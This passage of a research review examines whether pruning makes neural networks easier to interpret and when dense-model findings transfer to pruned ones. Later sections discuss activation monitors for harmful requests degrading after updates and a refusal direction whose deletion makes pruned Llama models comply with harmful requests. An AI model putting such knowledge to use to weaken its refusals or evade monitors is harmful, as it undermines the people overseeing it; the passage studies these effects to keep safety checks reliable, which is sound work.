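If someone runs this last search once on a dense network and once on its pruned version, and the circuits share only 10% of their connections, the difference may come from a reorganisation of the network or from the search itself. Two searches of the dense network alone might share even less. To separate the two explanations, one would repeat the search several times on each network, with the same sentences and replacement activations. If circuits from the dense network share 50% of their connections with one another and 48% with those from the pruned network, variation between searches explains nearly all of the difference. If the second figure is 20%, the network has probably changed. If repeated searches of the dense network share only 6%, the comparison is of little use, because the overlap can hardly fall any further.

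Researchers can also avoid the search by choosing the heads in advance, patching them in both networks with the same pairs of sentences, and comparing each head's direct contribution. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did this with the 26 known heads, so different search results cannot explain the changes they found. This method can miss computation that has moved outside the known circuit, so researchers would also need to measure how much of the logit difference comes from the remaining components.

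A pruned model that has had recovery training must also be compared with a finetuned dense model. The most informative model to test would be a pruned GPT-2 that had regained its original perplexity and its accuracy on these sentences. If the backup heads contributed much more in several such models, but not in the finetuned dense controls, that would be good evidence that pruning had shifted the computation to them.

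## Whether a pruned network is easier to interpret

A pruned network can be as easy to interpret as the dense one and still need a new interpretation. Suppose 40 of a layer's 100 neurons each respond to something recognisable, and one of them, neuron 7, responds to dogs. After pruning and retraining, 40 neurons may again respond to something recognisable, but neuron 7 may now respond to wheels. Someone who only counts such neurons will see no change, even though the old label for neuron 7 is wrong.

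Many people expect pruning to make a network easier to interpret, because fewer weights should leave less to explain. Whether the evidence supports this depends heavily on what one counts.

### Counting readable neurons

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, counted the neurons in ResNet-50 that match a concept people can name. They used network dissection, which runs the network on images whose pixels are labeled with concepts such as "dog" or "wood". For each neuron, it marks the regions where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then divides the area where these regions overlap a concept's pixels by the total area the two cover. A neuron counts as interpretable if this ratio is above 0.05 for at least one concept.

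This is a lenient test. If a neuron is highly active on 1,000 pixels, the images contain 3,000 dog pixels, and 300 pixels belong to both, the ratio is 300/3,700, or about 0.08. The neuron counts as a dog detector even though it misses 90% of the dog pixels.

Frankle and Bau pruned three ResNet-50 networks in rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time and rewinding the rest to their values from early in training. They examined 2,048 neurons in the last group of layers. Pruning did not make the networks more interpretable. Accuracy and the number of interpretable neurons both held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, and then both began to fall. The decline was gradual at first, so Frankle and Bau conclude that the networks stayed as interpretable as before until more than 90% of their weights were gone.

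They also checked whether the same neurons kept the same concepts. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable neurons were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched their original concept. So only about 56 of every 100 labels from the dense network would still be right, even though the total number of interpretable neurons had barely changed.

Pruning may not be the only reason that the other labels failed. After each round of pruning, the networks retrained from a point near the start of training, and Frankle and Bau do not describe retraining a dense network from the same point. Some neurons might therefore have changed concepts even without pruning. Frankle and Bau expected ordinary finetuning to give networks less opportunity to form new representations than this rewinding does, but they did not test it.

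### Scores that do not depend on good decisions

Von Rad and Seuffert measured how predictable GoogLeNet's neurons were after pruning. They used the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, which takes some images that activate a neuron strongly and some that activate it weakly. The score estimates how well an observer could tell, from visual similarity to these images alone, which of two new images activates the neuron more.

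This score had no significant correlation with the share of weights removed (0.092). Networks with an accuracy of 0.1%, which is chance level for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, could still score highly, because a neuron that responds to red things is easy to predict even if the network's answers are useless. In the output layer, where each neuron stands for one class, the score had no clear relation to how accurately the network recognised that class.

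The score therefore measures whether people can predict the behavior of single neurons, not whether they can understand the network's decisions. Von Rad and Seuffert also compared the accuracy, but not the interpretability score, of their dense network with extra training, so they could not separate the effect of pruning on interpretability from that of retraining.

*When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli et al., 2025) examined attribution maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced a prediction. It compared two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with two transformers, ViT-B/32 and SwinV2, retraining each after every round of pruning. The maps were scored by how much of the heat fell on the object in the image. For example, if a dog covers 1,000 pixels and 700 of the map's 1,000 hottest pixels lie on the dog, one of the scores is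 0.7.

In the convolutional networks, the scores stayed about the same or rose as accuracy fell at high sparsity. In ViT-B/32, the scores for one kind of map fell along with accuracy, while maps of the transformer's attention stayed stable. Results for SwinV2 were mixed. Cassano and colleagues also found that accuracy and map scores both improved at 15% sparsity in ResNet-18 and 25.8% in ResNet-50, which they call sweet spots. These improvements may be partly due to the additional training, or to chance, since the researchers compared many sparsities, scores and kinds of map.

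A map can score well without explaining the network correctly. If a network recognises a fish by the hands holding it, an accurate map would highlight the hands and score badly, because the hands are not part of the fish. A rising score could therefore mean that the network relies more on the object, or that the map has become less accurate.

### Weights that form clearer groups

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang compared dense and pruned versions of DeiT-III at five levels: weights, neurons, SAE features, circuits and attribution maps. The weights were the only level that pruning made simpler on every measure.

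To measure this, Zhang treated each feedforward block as a graph in which a connection is as strong as the absolute value of its weight. An algorithm split the graph into 12 groups of neurons, trying to keep strong connections inside the groups. The cut measures how far it succeeded:

cut = Σ (connection strength leaving group i) / (total connection strength of group i)

A low cut means that the groups are well separated, or modular. Sparse graphs are easier to split regardless of their weights, so Zhang also shuffled each weight matrix, including its zeros, and measured the cut again. The modularity gap is the average cut of the shuffled graphs minus the cut of the real one.

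The gap was 0.27 in both the dense network and the finetuned dense control, 0.54 after pruning with Wanda to 70% sparsity, and 1.03 at 90%. The cut is a sum over 12 groups, so a gap of 0.27 means that the share of connection strength leaving each group is, on average, about 2 percentage points lower than in a shuffled graph. At 70% sparsity, it is 4.5 points lower. Pruning to 70% doubled the gap, but most of the connection strength that crossed between groups in a shuffled graph still did so in the real one.

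Most of the increase came from which weights Wanda removed. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33, not much above the dense network's 0.27. Weights can also be modular without each group having a separate function. Zhang examined the circuits that produce the network's decisions to find out whether those decisions had become simpler.

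### Circuits with fewer weights but no fewer nodes

Zhang looked for circuits like the earlier one for American alligators, covering 100 classes in all. The components, or nodes, are neurons, dimensions of a layer's input or output, and parts of attention heads, and DeiT-III has 74,160 of them. The search gives each node i a number mᵢ, keeps the node if mᵢ is positive, and minimises

error in reproducing the network's decisions + λ Σ σ(mᵢ)

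The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the sum roughly counts the nodes kept. A larger λ therefore gives a smaller circuit.

The circuits had to reproduce the network's own decisions, not the correct labels, because a search that uses labels can find rules the network doesn't follow. When Zhang used such a search to look for circuits that assign images of an unrelated class to the target class, it found some in the dense network that did so with 92.9% accuracy.

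Zhang also had to limit the effect of LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. If the activations normally have a scale of 10 and ablating most nodes reduces it to 2, LayerNorm divides by 2 instead of 10, which makes each remaining node's signal five times as strong as in the full network. A few nodes can then have the effect that normally requires many. Zhang prevented this by dividing by at least the full network's scale.

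Finally, a circuit can be smaller simply because it copies the network less accurately. Zhang therefore compared circuits at equal fidelity, measured with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a network and its circuit each assign half of the images to the class, chance agreement is 50%, and 89% agreement gives a κ of 0.78. If each assigns only 20% of the images to the class, chance agreement is 68%, and the same 89% gives a κ of 0.66. Correcting for chance agreement matters because heavily pruned networks often miss the class.

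The table compares the circuits at equal fidelity. Both pruned networks had recovery training on labels.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Circuit size (% of all nodes) | Share of surviving weights (%) | Classes with a smaller circuit than in the dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7 | 15.0 | 22.8 | – |
| Wanda, 70% sparsity | 80.4 | 15.8 | 24.2 | 31 of 100 |
| Wanda, 90% sparsity | 61.5 | 15.8 | 24.9 | 32 of 100 |

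Pruning made the circuits larger by about 600 nodes on average, from 11,000 in the dense network. Distillation gave similar sizes, 15.6% at 70% sparsity and 15.9% at 90%. Circuits for different classes shared at least as large a fraction of their nodes as before pruning, so pruning did not separate the classes.

Counted in weights, however, the circuits look much smaller. The dense network's circuits contained 22.8% of its weights. At 70% sparsity, they contained 24.2% of the surviving 30%, which is about 7.3% of the original weights, or roughly a third as many as before. At 90% sparsity, the same calculation gives about 2.5%, or a ninth as many. The circuits have fewer weights only because the whole network does. If ten neurons each take input from the same ten others and pruning removes 70 of the 100 weights between them, explaining the circuit still requires understanding 20 neurons.

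Recovery training accounts for only part of the growth in nodes. A dense network finetuned without pruning had circuits 0.24 percentage points larger than the original dense network's, and the 70%-sparse network's circuits were another 0.58 points larger. Magnitude pruning to 70% enlarged the circuits most, by 2.12 points. In DeiT-B, circuits also grew after pruning with Wanda, but finetuning alone did not clearly change their size.

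The evidence that pruning makes circuits larger is weaker than the evidence that it does not make them smaller. When a random 10% of nodes were set to their average activations, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse network kept 50%, and the 90%-sparse network kept 2%. Pruned networks may therefore need larger circuits in this test because they tolerate ablation less well. When Zhang instead replaced the ablated nodes' activations with those from other images, the distilled 70%-sparse network still had larger circuits than the dense one, but the distilled 90%-sparse network's circuits did not clearly differ in size from the dense network's.

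The result also depends on how LayerNorm is handled. Without Zhang's limit on rescaling, the pruned networks' circuits looked slightly smaller than the dense network's, though the differences could have been due to chance. The circuits' absolute sizes are even less certain because they change with λ. In a test on 20 classes, the dense network's circuits shrank from 20.6% to 7.5% of the nodes as λ rose fourfold, though the pruned networks' circuits were larger than the dense network's at every setting.

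These results concern the size of circuits, not which nodes they contain. Because a network can contain several circuits for the same task, even two searches of one network can find different nodes. In Zhang's searches, only 65% of the nodes that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. An explanation of the dense network's circuit may therefore not apply to the pruned network, even if the two circuits are the same size.

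### Recovery training changes the scores too

The control described earlier showed that recovery training, rather than pruning, made DeiT-III's neurons worse at separating classes. Recovery training also confounds most of Zhang's other measures.

| Measure | Better if | Dense | Finetuned dense control | Wanda, 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of a neuron's response over classes | lower | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
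| How well SAE features separate classes | higher | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 |
| Attribution maps, insertion score | higher | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.766 |
| Attribution maps, deletion gain | higher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The insertion score measures how quickly the network becomes confident as pixels are added in the order the map ranks them, relative to its confidence on the full image. For deletion, Zhang removed the pixels with the highest map values first and recorded the average probability of the predicted class. The gain is how much lower this average is than the average from removing pixels in random order.

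Zhang compared the size of each change with how much it varied between classes or images. In 10 of 14 comparisons on neurons, SAE features and attribution maps, finetuning the dense network had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% sparsity. One reason is that finetuning raised the network's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89. A gentler finetune that reduced accuracy by less than a point still changed four of six measures at least as much as pruning did.

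Pruning affects SAE features beyond the effect of finetuning, but part of this may come from the SAEs themselves. They reconstructed the pruned networks' activations less well, and most of their features never became active. A second SAE trained on the dense network gave the same average score as the first, so ordinary variation between SAEs probably does not explain the drop in score.

Attribution maps can also seem to improve when the network has only become more fragile. In the dense network, the average probability during deletion was 0.216 when pixels were removed in the map's order and 0.394 when they were removed in a random order. In the 90%-sparse network, the figures were 0.084 and 0.093, so the map's order was hardly better than a random one. A lower probability normally suggests that the map ranked the important pixels first, but in the sparse network, removing almost any pixels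 lowered the probability.

Zhang compared the 70%-sparse network with the finetuned dense control and found no clear relation between changes in a class's circuit and changes in its scores on the other measures. The largest rank correlation was 0.15. If pruning had made decisions simpler, one might expect the classes whose circuits shrank most to score better on the other measures too.

### Putting weights back

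To test whether the dense network's circuits captured what each class depends on, Zhang used them to repair pruning damage. Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% sparsity in one step, with no recovery training, so the missing weights caused all of the damage. For each class, Zhang then restored missing weights that connected two nodes of that class's dense circuit and left the rest of the network pruned. Zhang measured damage as the drop in the average log-probability the network gave to the correct class.

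Restoring these weights after Wanda pruning undid 93% of the damage, summed over the 100 classes, although they made up an average of only 3.6% of the weights in the network's blocks. After magnitude pruning, the same method undid 81%.

Zhang compared this with restoring weights from other classes' circuits, from random sets of nodes, or from outside the circuit but with similar pruning scores. None of these undid more than 42% of the damage. A stricter comparison, after pruning with Wanda, restored exactly equal numbers of weights with similar scores in each layer. Restoring weights from the class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage, while restoring weights from outside it undid 8%.

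For American alligators, pruning lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the class's circuit brought it back to 92%. Restoring the circuit also undid 79% of the drop in log-probability, compared with 28% when weights from other classes' circuits were restored instead.

Zhang also tried choosing weights by how important they seemed for the class, without using a circuit. The best of these methods undid 65% of the damage from Wanda, compared with 95% for a new sample of weights from the circuit. Some methods based on the pruned network's gradients raised the class's probability on nearly every image. Zhang did not count these as repairs because the share of other classes' images that the network assigned to this class rose by 60 to 88 percentage points.

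This is strong evidence that a circuit found before pruning can locate the weights whose loss harms a class. The circuit's size may also help predict which classes are vulnerable. At 90% sparsity, after recovery training, classes with larger circuits before pruning tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 or higher. The relation held both for Wanda, which removed a larger share of the weights from larger circuits, and for magnitude pruning, which removed about the same share from every circuit. Heavier pruning of larger circuits therefore does not seem to fully explain it.

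Zhang ran the restoration test only with the dense network's circuits, and only on networks without recovery training, so the test does not show that a recovered network uses those circuits. Recovery training could instead restore a class's accuracy by strengthening other connections, as it does in the network with two identical units.

### Training a network to be sparse

A network can also be made sparse during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They usually reduced the number kept gradually over the first half of training, so the models started dense but did much of their learning while sparse. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000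 was nonzero.

They searched for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. At any given level of error on the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits of dense models that predicted code about equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could inspect all of them.

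Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If two brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. The full model did fail this way, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence for an explanation than a small circuit alone.

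Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Sparse training also produces a new model instead of explaining an existing one. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with added layers that translate between their activations. When they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became more likely to choose the other quotation mark.

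### Whether the small circuits are faithful

The 16-fold reduction is in the number of connections. A sparse model has fewer connections between any given set of nodes, so this figure alone does not show that its circuits need fewer nodes. Connection counts also fell in Zhang's pruned networks for this trivial reason.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison, counting nodes instead of connections. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The advantage of sparse training therefore does not seem to result only from measuring circuit size in connections. But Drori also found that the circuits could do something different from the full model.

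In one test, Drori used the search to look for a circuit that completes a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a nonsensical task that the model had no reason to learn. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Choosing "he" or "she" correctly took about ten nodes. Small, accurate circuits can therefore appear even for behaviour that the model does not have, much as Zhang's label-based search found rules that the dense network did not follow.

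Nodes could also change roles once the search had removed the rest of the network. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. In another case, a head attended strongly to the name in the full model, but in the circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit worked anyway because the nodes it kept were active almost only on names.

Drori then tested whether the circuits handle new sentences the same way the full model does. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person. During the search for circuits, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names have the same gender, the second rule always gives the wrong pronoun. The full model was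 still right on 81% of these sentences, but many of the 77 circuits that had passed the original test were almost always wrong.

LayerNorm explains some of these failures. When Drori fixed its scale to the full model's, the circuits became much larger. They also handled same-gender names better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so rescaling is not the only problem.

Drori concludes that the method for finding circuits is flawed, but does not conclude that sparse training should be abandoned. The criticism also applies less directly to Gao and colleagues' own circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori suspects that using averages might have given more faithful circuits but required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits also fail stricter tests, although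 removing the circuits' nodes from the full model severely harmed its performance.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the circuit search by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, find where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. They then put the weight back only where the rule applies and measure

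recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and using it only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.002, recovery is 0.8 because 80% of the increase is undone. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75, and if using the weight everywhere except where the rule applies gives a recovery of no more than 0.25. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, and the result must hold on new text.

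| Model | Weights removed | Interpretable share of the remaining weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | about 99% | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model of simple stories | about 98% | 9.6 |
| Dense model with the same architecture as Drori's | none | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M | none | 0.4 |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest because they use the same architecture and kind of text. It supports the idea that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand, even if the circuits are not always faithful. However, about 85–90% of the sparse models' remaining weights had no short rule that reliably described them. Part of the difference may also arise because single weights in dense models usually have less effect, so their roles are harder to measure.

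### Why pruning and sparse training might differ

Zhang proposes that training can organise a network's computation around sparsity, while pruning removes weights from an existing computation. If ten neurons each carry a tenth of the evidence for a class, pruning may remove most of each neuron's incoming weights and still leave all ten contributing. A network trained with few connections may instead put the evidence in one neuron, because it has too few connections to spread the evidence across ten. Wanda and magnitude pruning also choose weights without considering classes, so nothing in either method favours a separate circuit for each class.

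Other results fit this explanation. Senthil Kumar's method needed both cuts and training to produce small circuits. Zhang also cites Yan and colleagues, who rewrote a trained language model's weights as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits at equal fidelity. Their method creates new units, whereas pruning keeps the old ones.

But the difference could have other causes. Zhang studied image classifiers with 70% and 90% of their weights removed, while Gao and colleagues studied language models with as few as 0.1% of their weights remaining. Choosing between two endings for a line of code may also use a smaller part of a network than distinguishing an alligator from 999 other classes. Zhang's recovery training lasted only two epochs, which may have been too short for the computation to reorganise.

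Zhang suggests testing the explanation by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. The most useful comparison would be with a pruned network of the same sparsity and accuracy, using the same limit on LayerNorm and counting nodes at equal fidelity. If the network trained from scratch had clearly smaller circuits, that would strongly support Zhang's explanation. If its circuits were just as large, Gao and colleagues' result would more likely be due to the extreme sparsity, the simpler tasks or the circuit search.

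A winning ticket would be an informative third case because it keeps the mask from pruning but is sparse for most of its training. If tickets had smaller circuits than networks that kept their trained weights and had brief recovery training, the length of sparse training would matter. If only the network whose connections were selected during training had small circuits, the fixed mask would more likely be what prevents them.

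## When a reading of the dense network holds for the pruned one

Whether or not pruning makes a network easier to interpret, researchers who have already explained the dense network will want to know if their explanation still applies. The usual argument for keeping it has four steps:

1. The pruned network is as accurate as the dense one.
2. So it computes the same function, giving the same output for every input.
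3. So it computes that function in the same way.
4. So any reading, or interpretation, of the dense network is also true of the pruned one.

### Where the argument fails

Similar accuracy does not show that a pruned network gives the same answers as the dense one. When Dutta and colleagues pruned Llama2-13b, more and more of its answers changed even though its accuracy barely did. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, therefore counts how many of a compressed model's decisions differ from those of the full-precision model.

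The third step does not follow from the second either. The earlier network with two identical units computes exactly the same function after pruning and retraining, but one unit now contributes what two did before. Experiments on real networks cannot test this step on its own, because the networks' outputs always change a little. The experiments can only test whether similar performance implies similar computation.

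Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran such a test on Gemma-2-2B, using one SAE trained on the dense model to record each feature's activations on the same text before and after compression. A feature counted as surviving if the two sets of activations had a correlation above 0.9. Magnitude pruning to 16% sparsity raised perplexity by 6%, but only 39% of the active features survived. Nearly all the others had correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, so pruning had distorted them without destroying them. The exact share depends on the 0.9 threshold, and Duan measured perplexity on short blocks of text, on which the dense model's perplexity was already high, at 459.

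The last step depends on what "in the same way" means. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections can make a statement about "neuron 1" false even though the network works as before. The step is valid only if "in the same way" means that every part named in the reading has kept its role, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

### A stronger argument

A better argument doesn't start from accuracy. It has two premises, both of which researchers can measure:

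- On the inputs that the reading covers, pruning changes the relevant activations very little.
- The interventions that supported the reading in the dense network have the same effects in the pruned one.

If both are true, the reading probably holds for those inputs, about as precisely as the measurements agree.

The first premise guarantees that some readings of the dense network hold for the pruned one. For example, a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations x. It computes a score s = w · x + b and predicts "yes" if the score is positive. If pruning shifts the activations by δ, the score changes by at most ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖. With a score of 3 and ‖w‖ = 2, the prediction cannot change unless ‖δ‖ is at least 1.5.

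That guarantee covers the probe's prediction, but not how the network uses the activations. In the two-unit network, pruning leaves the surviving unit's activation unchanged, but ablating that unit removes a larger share of the output than it did before. So small changes in activations are not enough without the second premise.

Gupte and colleagues make a similar argument for SAEs, based on perturbation energy and four groups of scores. They claim that if all four groups stay the same after pruning, every standard SAE-based analysis carries over to the pruned network. One group measures feature absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "snake" because a snake feature already covers that word.

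Magnitude pruning slightly improved the average absorption score in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.084 to 0.080, but greatly weakened the effect of deleting features. Tests of when features activate can therefore miss damage that interventions reveal. All four groups are averages over many features, so even together they cannot guarantee that any particular feature has kept its meaning.

### Four kinds of reading

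Readings differ in how much they claim, and so in how easily pruning can make them false.

| Claim about the dense network | What pruning could change | Test on the pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| The layer contains information about X | The information may be gone | Train a new probe on the layer |
| This direction stands for X | The direction may rotate, weaken or gain another meaning | Use the old direction to detect X, then add or delete it |
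| This component does Y | It may be gone, receive different inputs or have less effect | Patch it with the same inputs as before |
| Only this component does Y | Other components may share the work | Ablate it and look for Y elsewhere |

**Information in a layer.** When an old probe stops working, the layer may still contain the information. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models to detect content such as harmful requests and personal data. A probe's AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which it scores the positive example higher. Finetuning the models with small sets of added weights lowered the old probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probes on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC.

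The information had survived, but the old probes no longer matched how the models represented it. Duan also repaired the probes without labels. The method runs the same texts through both models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Duan did not prune the models, but the same repair could show whether a pruned network still holds information that an old probe no longer detects.

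Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the direction in activation space that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. They subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, at many layers and token positions, and chose the difference that worked best. In models pruned to 50% sparsity, a single direction still controlled refusal. Deleting it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

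But the direction in the pruned models was not clearly the same as the dense model's. The cosine between the two was 0.34 to 0.54 in three pruned versions of Llama-2-7B, and 0.73 and 0.90 in two pruned versions of Llama-3-8B. Only in the model with a cosine of 0.90 did the best direction come from the same layer and token position as in the dense model. In the other four, the layer or position differed, which may partly explain their lower cosines.

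One intervention suggests that the dense model's refusal direction still mattered after pruning. When Chhabra and Khalili strengthened this direction in the pruned models' weights, the models complied with fewer harmful requests in most tests. They don't report a comparison with random directions, which would show whether the effect was specific to the refusal direction. They also report the pruned models' task accuracy without the dense models' for comparison, so it is unclear how much pruning reduced performance.

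A cosine also needs a baseline, because two estimates of the same direction differ by chance. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives the expected cosine between two estimates, each made from half of the prompts:

cos ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of neurons in the layer, and ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of a single neuron. In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with d = 1,536 and ρ = 61, the expected cosine is 0.994 with 256 prompts of each kind and 0.982 with 89.

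Varshney objects that Chhabra and Khalili do not report n, but they describe using 128 prompts of each kind. Extending Varshney's measurement to Chhabra and Khalili's larger models gives an expected cosine of about 0.97 or 0.99, depending on how one scales ρ. The cosine of 0.90 is clearly below both, so the direction probably moved even where its position stayed the same. Varshney recommends measuring the baseline inside the compressed model, since compression may also make the estimate noisier.

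Pruning can also shift a probe's scores enough to cause errors without changing the AUC. Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests scores of 3 and 5 and two harmless ones scores of 1 and −1, with a threshold of 2. If pruning lowers every score by 2, the harmful requests still rank highest, so the AUC is still 1. But one of them now scores 1 and falls below the threshold. In Varshney's simulation, a shift of this kind lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0% without changing the AUC. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss from a large shift, but at most 37% when the signal had weakened.

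A head or neuron can keep its weights after pruning and still do something different, as the name movers did when they copied the wrong name. Confirming that its role is unchanged therefore requires checking both what information reaches it and how its output affects the network. A circuit from the dense network can still be useful, since Zhang's restoration test used such circuits to find the weights that a damaged class depended on.

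The claim that only one component carries a signal is the hardest to confirm, because it is also about every other component. Pruning can make it false if retraining builds a second route. Pruning can also make it true, as with "only the first unit carries the signal", which is false of the dense two-unit network but becomes true after pruning.

### A short procedure

The following steps combine these tests with the controls from earlier sections:

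1. State the claim with its size and the inputs it covers, and decide in advance how large a difference would make it false.
2. Compare the two networks' answers item by item.
3. Repeat the original measurements and interventions on the pruned network, using the same inputs and replacement activations.
4. Give the dense network the same recovery training, and repeat both procedures with several random seeds.
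5. If the claim came from a search or an SAE, repeat that too, several times on each network.
6. Compare the change after pruning with the variation in these controls, and revise the part of the claim that failed.

Step 2 also applies to a probe's answers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined changes in batch size and numerical precision, and found that two to nine times as many answers changed as the difference in overall accuracy implied.

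In an invented example, a researcher claims that one attention head in a dense model attends to the right name, copies it to the output and contributes half of the logit difference. Someone then prunes the model and trains it until it is as accurate as before and gives the same answer as the original on 98% of the test sentences. The invented results below cover five pruned models and five finetuned dense controls. The logit difference is 3.0 in the original model and stays near 3.0 in the other ten.

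| Measurement | Dense network | Finetuned dense controls | Pruned networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's attention to the right name (%) | 60 | 57–61 | 55–60 |
| Head's direct contribution | 1.5 | 1.4–1.6 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Fall in logit difference after ablating the head | 1.2 | 1.1–1.3 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Direct contribution of a second head | 0.2 | 0.1–0.3 | 1.0–1.2 |

The head still attends to the right name and copies it, but it no longer contributes half of the difference, and the second head now contributes more. Recovery training alone does not explain this, because the controls barely changed. If the head's contribution had also fallen to about 0.7 in the controls, the claim would still be false of the pruned model, but pruning would not be the reason.

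If the researchers had found the second head by searching the pruned networks instead of choosing it in advance, they would also have needed to repeat the search on the dense controls.

### From the pruned network back to the dense one

Researchers may also want to study a pruned network because it is smaller, then draw conclusions about the original. This inference has the same weakness. The remaining parts may have taken over work that other parts did in the original, as in the two-unit network, so a connection's absence from the pruned network does not show that it did nothing in the original.

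One hope was that all equally good networks for a task share a core that pruning would expose. The idea was that these networks lie on a connected ridge of low loss, sometimes called a Rashomon ridge, and that one can move along it in small steps without raising the loss. Small steps supposedly cannot replace one working mechanism with another, so the sparsest network on the ridge would show how all the others work.

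A simple example shows why this can fail. Suppose a network recognises lemons with the score

a · colour + (1 − a) · shape

and that colour and shape always agree in the training images. The loss is then the same for every a from 0 to 1. A network with a = 0.5 can move smoothly to a = 1, where it needs only colour, or to a = 0, where it needs only shape. Both ends are equally sparse and equally accurate on the training images, but they give different answers for a green lemon. There are two possible cores, and neither gives a complete account of the network that used both cues.

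At a = 0.5, each cue contributes half of the score, so neither is in reserve. Defenders of the idea argue that a fully trained network has no spare mechanism, but that argument doesn't apply to these two cues.

In one informal experiment, researchers trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers separately, penalised large weights and deleted the smallest ones. They then compared the networks' outputs on handwritten digits, which were not in the training data. The outputs of most pairs of networks had a cosine similarity above 0.6, but pruning did not clearly make the networks derived from one classifier more similar to those derived from the other. The experiment gives little reason to expect a shared core, but it doesn't rule one out, because outputs on unfamiliar images are only indirect evidence of how a network works.

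Researchers can still use a pruned network to decide what to look for in the dense one. If a head seems to copy names in the pruned network, they can patch the same head in the dense network to test whether it does so there too.

### Interpreting the deployed model or the difference

The most direct solution is to interpret the network that people will use. A model that behaves acceptably can become harmful after pruning, so safety checks must cover the deployed version.

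Estimating a direction again for the pruned network may take a few hundred prompts, while training a new set of SAEs takes much more compute. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so with one SAE per layer, three pruned versions would need 78 new SAEs. The features of each new SAE would also need new labels, and they might differ from the old ones just because the random seed changed.

A crosscoder can show more directly what changed. It is a joint dictionary for two models, trained on both models' activations for the same text. Each feature j has a single strength fⱼ but a separate direction in each model:

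dense activations ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(dense)

pruned activations ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(pruned)

If a feature's direction has zero length in the pruned model, the feature seems to exist only in the dense one. However, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that a common training penalty can create such differences. Suppose that a feature has strength 1 and contributes an amount c to a model's activations. Training then chooses the length d that minimises

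(c − d)² + λd

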